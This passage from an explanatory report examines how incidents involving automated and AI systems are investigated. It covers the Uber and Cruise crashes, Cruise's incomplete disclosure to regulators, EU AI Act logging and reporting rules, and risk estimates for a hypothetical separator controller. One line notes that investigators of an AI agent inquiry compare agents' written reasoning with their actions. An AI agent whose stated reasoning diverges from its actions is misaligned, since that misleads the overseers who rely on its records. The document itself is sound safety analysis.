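An earlier NTSB investigation shows that an output log can be misleading. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the operator.

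| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Approaches at about 44 miles an hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and ignores her earlier movement after each change | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
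| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Travelling at 39 miles an hour | Starts to steer |

The operator's job was to watch the road, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding. That would probably have been enough to avoid the collision or reduce its force. An investigator who had only the car's outputs might instead conclude that the operator had no time to respond, because the car gave its only alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

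Video of the road could also have misled investigators by making Herzberg seem almost invisible in the dark. She appears in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video.

The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log contained no entries or alerts from that time. This alone would not prove that she wasn't looking at it, but the camera showed her looking lower than the tablet, and other records showed that her phone had been streaming a video for the whole trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads.

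The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction, and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two operators to one. The second operator used to record notes about the drive, so the remaining operator had to look away from the road to enter them. Recording reasons can make oversight harder if the overseer has to do it while watching for danger.

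### Looking beyond operator error

The Tempe operator was watching a video instead of the road. An investigation that stopped there would be accurate, but the obvious remedy would be to hire a more careful operator, who would have the same dull task in the same car.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the ideas of safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. Leveson argues that investigators who follow a chain of events backwards tend to stop at a technical fault or a person's mistake and overlook the conditions that produced it. Hindsight makes this worse, because investigators already know which moment was critical.

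In Leveson's accident model, safety depends on enforcing constraints, such as keeping a car from hitting pedestrians. The controllers that enforce them can be people, machines or organisations. According to Dobbe, each controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening and a model of how the process behaves. Accidents often occur when that model no longer matches reality.

Leveson's method for investigating accidents is called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). Her 2019 handbook divides it into five parts:

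1. Gather the basic facts about the loss, the hazard and the events, without assigning blame.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they receive.
3. Examine each controller and ask why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes.
5. Recommend improvements.

The NTSB's evidence from Tempe shows what CAST adds, although the NTSB did not use the method. In the control structure, the operator supervised the car, Uber's managers supervised the operator, and the state of Arizona supervised Uber. The managers wanted attentive operators and had cameras to check on them, but rarely looked at the video. They assumed that an attentive operator would take over in time, even though decades of research had shown that people are poor at monitoring reliable automation.

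The engineers had designed the car to hold back emergency braking so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres, and they too relied on the safety driver to respond instead. Each decision had a reason, but together they left her as almost the only safeguard against a crash, and Uber had no safety department that might have noticed this.

A practical weakness of CAST is that investigators can always find another contributing factor. A company that receives 40 findings may fix only the ten cheapest. The NTSB's "probable cause" statement sets priorities more clearly, but readers may stop at its first line, which in the Tempe case concerns the operator. Johnsen and Park treat "human error" as the start of an analysis. They draw on an Australian method in which investigators start with the events, then examine local conditions, barriers, the organisation and its regulator.

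### Who takes the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish describes a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A human operator who had little control over an accident can bear the blame for it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish named this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

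The separator operator would be in this position if the company blamed her for an overfill that happened while her screen showed a normal level. A recording of the screen would clear her. Operators may dislike having their work recorded, but the records can protect them in cases like this.

The Tempe operator fits the description less well. She could steer and brake, and probably had enough time to do so. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecuting her but not Uber looks one-sided given the company's part in the crash, but that does not mean she did nothing wrong.

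Individual duties still matter because other people rely on them. Herzberg could not check Uber's management, but she should have been able to count on somebody watching the road. If investigators attributed every lapse to the surrounding system, operators would also have less reason to put their phones away. European aviation law tries to settle which actions to punish through the idea of a "just culture". As Johnsen and Park quote it, staff should not face punishment for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated.

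The Tempe operator probably crossed that line by streaming video on her phone. Her general inattention is harder to judge, because supervisors reviewed the recordings so rarely that Uber could not have known whether other operators behaved the same way. It is fairest to judge her for what she controlled, which included her phone use but not the staffing or the braking design.

### The Cruise collision and what regulators heard

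In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent.

The pedestrian entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. Immediate braking would have avoided the impact, but the car did not send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact. It hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the event as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped because a wheel was slipping, and its software never recognised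 that a person was trapped.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving again. It had started moving a twentieth of a second after it stopped, too soon for anyone to prevent it, so operator error does not explain the movement. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again.

The remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Cruise then failed to inform regulators clearly. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met government officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself".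 In three meetings, internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

Records of the meetings were also incomplete, and Quinn Emanuel could not determine conclusively which video Cruise had shown the department. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the firm's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000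 fine.

The law firm was investigating Cruise and its owner, General Motors, which were also its clients and had chosen the questions. Its report is detailed and often critical, but it excludes the safety of the cars from its scope. Stanford CIS points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors.

Outside investigators depend on a company's records even more when an incident happens entirely on its computers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an inquiry into OpenAI's AI agents in August 2026. The records included more than 70,000 messages and files. An agent's written reasoning can suggest why it took an action, but investigators have to compare that reasoning with what the agent did.

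### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for deployers.

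For most systems, Article 12 does not list the overseer's screen or actions among the things to record. A provider might therefore comply even if its logs don't show whether a person could have intervened. Remote biometric identification systems are an exception, since their logs must identify the people who verified the results.

Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. If the AI maintenance planner wrongly extended a test interval to three years, the mistake might go unnoticed until long after the company had deleted the logs. Since the retention period has to suit the system's purpose, the company should keep the logs at least until the next test.

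Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 73 requires the provider to report to the authorities as soon as it has established that the AI caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadline for reporting depends on the harm.

| Serious incident | Latest report after the company becomes aware of it |
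|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Engineers should copy the separator's faulty controller before they correct it.

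These deadlines are useful only if the company finds out about the incident. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum post, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later when the NTSB contacted it. Separate vehicle laws cover most such cases in Europe, but a supplier of industrial AI could also be unaware of an accident at a customer's plant.

Articles 12, 19 and 26 are among the high-risk duties postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect until the rules defining them apply.

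### Learning and liability

Safety investigators want people to speak openly, but courts can use the same evidence to decide who should pay compensation or face punishment. This gives people a reason to say less.

The United States partly addresses this by separating the two processes. The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. Other authorities can still act on the same event. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia BlueCruise driver with homicide, and Newsday reported that the case was still pending. Fortune (2024) reported inquiries by the Justice Department and the financial regulator after the Cruise collision.

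A driver in that position may sensibly refuse an interview. A company may restrict what its engineers write down, or ask its lawyers to run the investigation to keep the results confidential. Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise is marked confidential on every page, although Cruise later published it.

Keeping everything confidential would be unfair to victims, who often can't prove what went wrong without the company's data. The EU's product liability rules for products sold from 9 December 2026 let a court order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court can presume the product was defective. This makes hiding records less attractive, but it could also encourage companies to keep fewer of them, so mandatory logging is important for compensation as well as safety.

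A reasonable compromise is to let both investigators and courts use machine records, and to protect what people say in safety interviews more strongly. International aviation rules similarly protect witness statements, although a court can order their release if it decides that the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations.

The separation is never complete. Suppose the separator operator tells investigators that she silenced an alarm, and this leads them to a log entry nobody had noticed. A prosecutor can use the log even if the interview stays confidential. Her employer can promise not to punish honest mistakes, but it can't make that promise for the prosecutor, and it should tell her so before the interview starts.

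## Turning findings into safer systems

An investigation makes a system safer only if somebody acts on its findings. The company has to change the AI, the barriers around it or the way people work with it, and then check that the change helped.

### A near miss on the separator

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose the separator's crew restart two wells within ten minutes of each other, and the AI controller responds by closing the outlet valve. The level rises by two percentage points a minute. The alarm sounds at 60 per cent, but the restarts have set off a dozen other alarms, and the operator takes seven minutes to respond. The valve takes another two minutes to open, so the level peaks at 78 per cent, two points below the trip.

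The company investigates even though nothing spilled and production never stopped, and it finds two weaknesses. The training data included single restarts but no double ones, and the level alarm sounded like all the others.

### Revising the hazard analysis

The engineers first correct their estimate of the risk. Their earlier figure was 0.0001 accidents a year, based on one dangerous AI error every 10 years. But double restarts happen about four times a year at each separator, and replays suggest that the AI closes the valve in one of the four. With so many alarms sounding, the operator probably fails about 1 time in 5 instead of 1 in 10. With the trip failing 1 time in 100, the new estimate is:

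1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 a year

That is 20 times the old figure, even without counting faults that the operator and the trip share. Across 40 separators, it means an accident about every 12 years.

IET warns that AI outside the safety system can still raise the risk by making that system act more often. Even if the trip is as reliable as before, each extra demand is another chance for it to fail.

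The engineers should also look for similar gaps. IET lists standard guidewords, such as "too late", "as well as" and "opposite", which prompt a team to ask how a function could go wrong. The team might use "as well as" to ask what the AI does if a well restarts while the compressor is starting up. IET suggests including a data scientist, who may know of failure modes that the process engineers do not.

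### Choosing a change

The company has several options, and each can cause new problems.

| What to change | On the separator | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Retrain the AI on simulated double restarts | It handles some other surge worse |
| Operating limits | Put the conventional controller in charge before a second well restarts | More handovers, and more confusion over who controls the valve |
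| Monitor | Switch controllers automatically if the outlet closes during high inflow | Needless switches |
| Interface | Give the level alarm its own sound and hide minor restart alarms | A hidden alarm turns out to matter |
| Staffing | Add a second operator during restarts | Each assumes that the other is watching |
| Training | Practise double restarts on a simulator | Skills fade between drills |

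Training is quick and cheap, but halving the operator's failure rate would only halve the risk. A new operating limit would reduce the risk much more. For example, the company could install an interlock that keeps the second well shut until the conventional controller has taken over. If the interlock works 95 per cent of the time, the risk from double restarts falls from 0.002 to 0.0001 accidents a year.

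The company chooses the interlock and gives the level alarm its own sound. It postpones retraining because a new model would take months to test.

### Testing and releasing the change

Before making the change, the engineers work out what else it could affect, which IET calls an impact analysis. The conventional controller has to handle a double restart, but so far the engineers have verified it only for levels that rise by up to two points a minute. If the interlock's signal fails, the crew cannot restart the second well, and somebody may be tempted to bypass the interlock. There will also be no data from the AI controlling the valve during double restarts, so the engineers will have to use simulations to train a future version for them.

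The engineers then simulate 200 double restarts of different sizes and disconnect the interlock's signal. They also repeat the earlier tests against the original pass criteria, as IET recommends. Operators who did not help design the interlock try it on the simulator.

Change control means nobody alters the system without a recorded reason, test results, an approval and a way to restore the previous version. The company installs the interlock on one separator, and the crew carry out two planned double restarts while engineers watch. If these go well, the company installs it on the other 39. Every shift gets the new procedure before its next restart.

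The last step is to check whether the risk has fallen. At the old rate of one AI error per separator per year, a single separator would have a 37 per cent chance of an error-free year even if the interlock had no effect. Forty separators would average about 10 errors in three months at that rate, so an error-free quarter would be strong evidence that the interlock works. It would not directly confirm that accidents had become rarer, because they were already too rare for a change in their rate to be measured.

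### What Norwegian audits found

Companies have skipped several of these steps. *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022), by the regulator Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (now Havtil), describes a drilling rig that used software called Novos to automate parts of the work. The report calls this automated drilling control rather than AI, but like an AI's overseers, the drillers had to monitor the system and intervene if it failed.

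The audit found seven breaches of the regulations. Equinor, which operated the field, had planned to evaluate Novos after its use on the first three rigs but never did. At least eight facilities adopted Novos before Equinor had shown that the system met the requirements.

KCA Deutag, the drilling contractor, was responsible for handling problems on the rig. A 2019 review found faults in the user interface, but the contractor soon closed the finding without taking action because the supplier had promised to fix the faults in future updates. Those updates made mostly minor changes to the graphics, and some created new problems for the drillers, who had not received enough training on them. KCA Deutag also cancelled a planned human factors analysis and a measure on the risks of switching between automatic and manual mode.

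The problem remained after the audit. According to Havtil's *Order to Equinor* (2025), Equinor had put Novos on more rigs by September 2025, although the system's qualification, the formal demonstration that a technology meets the requirements, had not progressed since 2022. Equinor still rated the system "ready for first use". Havtil called this a serious breach and ordered Equinor to complete the demonstration by 1 June 2026, and before using Novos on any more facilities.

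Havtil's *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026) reports breaches at another company in three of the same areas: qualification, analysis and the handling of earlier breaches. A few audits cannot show how common such failings are, especially as regulators tend to inspect where they expect problems. But these audits are a good reason not to treat a "closed" finding as evidence of lower risk unless somebody has measured the effect.

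A company can also lose control of changes to its systems without knowing it. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for Havtil, report that suppliers do not always tell buyers when they change a digital system, or document which version of a model is in use. The separator's engineers could test their interlock thoroughly and then find that the supplier had replaced the AI.

### What overseers' daily work can reveal

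Accidents are too rare to guide most improvements, but overseers produce useful evidence every day. Overrides identify outputs that somebody thought were wrong. Near misses show which barriers failed and how much margin remained. False alarms use up attention that operators need for real ones, and late responses suggest the design allows too little time. On the separator, the company could count how often the level passes 70 per cent, how long operators take to respond and how many alarms need no action.

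These counts are most useful when engineers can link them to operating conditions. A total of 20 overrides in a month is of little use until somebody notices that 15 of them happened during well restarts. The sample also has to cover demanding periods. KCA Deutag checked its alarm load once a year using a single week of data, and could not show that the week represented the rig's different operations.

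A low override rate does not prove that the AI is good, as the example of the two overseers showed earlier. A falling rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose planners rightly override 4 per cent of the AI maintenance planner's outputs in January but only 1 per cent in December. This fall does not by itself confirm the supplier's claim that the AI has improved.

The company can check this claim with seeded test cases, the planted errors described earlier. The share of them that planners catch allows it to estimate how often the AI is really wrong:

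AI error rate ≈ rate of correct overrides / share of seeded errors caught

| | Correct overrides | Seeded errors caught | Estimated AI error rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 80% | 5% | 1% |
| December, if the AI has improved | 1% | 80% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| December, if the planners have stopped checking | 1% | 20% | 5% | 4% |

In the last case, the AI is no better than it was in January, and four times as many errors get through. The estimate is reliable only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A misspelt valve name is much easier to notice than a plausible but wrong test date. If the planners miss a seeded error, the company also has to remove it before a technician acts on it.

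Independent review can estimate how many errors people miss without planting fake ones. A second planner checks a random sample of accepted outputs without knowing what the first planner decided. If she finds errors in 8 of 200 outputs, about 4 per cent of accepted outputs contain errors. This takes more time, and she may overlook the same things as her colleague.

Operators may also override automation for reasons that have little to do with errors. The drillers in the 2022 audit switched to manual when they doubted the automation, but also when it was too slow to meet their performance targets. An engineer who counted every switch as a fault would have been wrong about some of them. A short on-screen list of reasons would help engineers tell these cases apart, provided that operators can choose one in seconds.

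### The danger of retraining on corrections

Overseers' corrections could serve as training data. Markussen and colleagues suggest continuously adjusting a model on new data and feedback as one way to stop it deteriorating, but they warn of feedback loops, in which a model's outputs influence the data it later learns from.

The overseer described in an earlier part reviewed 1,000 recommendations and rejected 30 of the 50 wrong ones, but also 40 good ones. The company might retrain the AI on her decisions, treating everything she accepted as right and everything she rejected as wrong.

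| | She accepted it | She rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 910 correct labels | 40 wrong labels |
| The AI was wrong | 20 wrong labels | 30 correct labels |

The training data then contain 60 wrong labels, although the AI made only 50 errors. More than half of her rejections were mistakes. The 20 errors she accepted may do more damage, because the AI learns to repeat the mistakes she does not notice. Over several rounds of retraining, she and the AI could increasingly agree on wrong answers. The override rate would then fall, so the system would seem to be improving.

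The company should therefore have an independent expert check the corrections and a sample of the outputs that overseers accepted. It should also keep a separate set of test cases, and exclude both these and the seeded errors from the training data. Where possible, it should use measured results instead of opinions, such as checking whether the separator's level rose after a valve command instead of relying on the operator's approval of the command.

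### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a retrained controller handles 300 surges without a dangerous error. If it fails in a share *p* of surges, and each surge is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01

As with the operator's 299 drills, a failure-free record of this length is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 100. Dividing three by the number of failure-free trials gives the approximate upper bound on the failure rate, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 surges. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

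The surges must also be representative. Three hundred mild surges provide little evidence about a severe one. If one pipeline problem sends a surge into 10 separators at once, the result is closer to one trial than to 10.

Updates to the model limit the evidence further. If each separator has a surge about once a month, 40 separators take seven and a half months to record 300 surges. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, each version will see only about 120 surges, which gives a bound of 2.5 per cent. Engineers could carry some evidence over if they showed that the update did not affect how the AI handles surges, but this is hard to show for a neural network, because retraining can change its output for any input. The independent trip's test record, by contrast, stays valid for as long as nobody changes the trip.

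### Four schemes for learning from many companies

One company sees few failures, so regulators have set up schemes that collect evidence more widely or control what manufacturers change.

| Scheme | What it covers | Would it pick up a near miss like the separator's? | What it has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential aviation reporting in the US | Voluntary reports from pilots, controllers and other staff | Yes, if somebody reports it | Has led to safety warnings across the industry |
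| US crash reporting for automated vehicles | Certain crashes, which companies must report | No, because nothing crashed | Has contributed to investigations and recalls |
| Monitoring under Article 72 of the EU's AI Act | Performance data that providers collect | Only if the provider's plan covers it | Little so far |
| Pre-approved change plans for medical AI in the US | Future changes and how the manufacturer will test them | No, it deals with changes | Lets manufacturers make planned updates sooner |

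The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a failure to share a warning. In 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew. The reporting system began in 1976. The space agency NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs it and removes names from the reports. People who report an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often a problem occurs.

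The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the rules from 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a crash instead of one (Mondaq, *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*). They no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). ASA, a trade association, adds that they no longer have to report automated vehicle crashes involving less than $1,000 in damage.

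Fewer duplicates and more time to establish the facts should improve the data. Dropping minor crashes is harder to justify, because a car that scrapes a bollard may have the same fault as one that later hits a person. Comparisons over time also need care, since NHTSA acknowledges that companies sometimes reported the wrong type of automation under earlier versions of the order.

The scheme has helped bring about changes. After an NHTSA investigation into collisions with gates and chains, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 to correct their software. But the scheme depends on companies reporting honestly. In 2023, Cruise left out of its crash reports that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and it later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

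Article 72 comes closest to the improvement process described above. It requires providers of high-risk AI to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, according to a written plan. Much of that data belongs to deployers, who may not want to share it. The duty will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

A manufacturer of medical AI can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA, the US medical regulator, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it might retrain a mammography AI on images from a new scanner, provided that the AI still detects a specified share of cancers. The plan sets this threshold before anyone has seen the results. However,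 it covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, so a correction prompted by an unexpected failure may still need a full review.

### Missing reports and lessons that do not travel

Lootz and colleagues argue that investigations of near misses in Norway's offshore industry have contributed significantly to a long-term fall in major-accident risk, because companies used the findings to improve maintenance, procedures and emergency drills. But they found that the industry had no criteria for reporting AI-related incidents, that Havtil had received no reports of any, and that nobody had investigated one. In a letter to companies, Havtil says that knowledge is limited about the incidents that may occur and how AI may contribute to them, and concludes that companies should take a precautionary approach.

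An absence of reports is as ambiguous as an absence of overrides. The separator's near miss might appear in the records only as "high level during well restart", with no mention of the AI. It would help to require staff to report any event in which an AI output, or a missing one, contributed to the need for a person or a safety function to step in.

A company can estimate how many events its staff fail to report by comparing their reports with the system logs. Suppose operators report 12 near misses in a year, and a search of the logs finds 30, with 6 on both lists. The operators reported 6 of the 30 in the logs, or one in five. If they reported the same share of all near misses, there were about 60, of which about 24 are on neither list. The real number is probably higher, because the most obvious events tend to appear on both lists. If reports double after a campaign to encourage them,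 the likely reason is better reporting, so managers should not treat the increase as a decline in safety.

Companies also have reasons to keep such events to themselves, including legal liability and competition. But another operator using the same AI needs to know only which version closed the outlet, under what conditions, and what stopped the level from rising, not the company's production figures. The supplier is in the best position to warn every customer but may fear losing sales, so buyers should require such warnings in the contract.

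Even shared records can be hard to use. DNV says the incident data Havtil has collected over several decades is high in quality but difficult to access for systematic learning. DNV is testing an AI search tool on the data. An engineer planning a well restart may never see a report from another platform filed under "separator, high level". If she found it in time, she could simulate a double restart before her crew attempted one.
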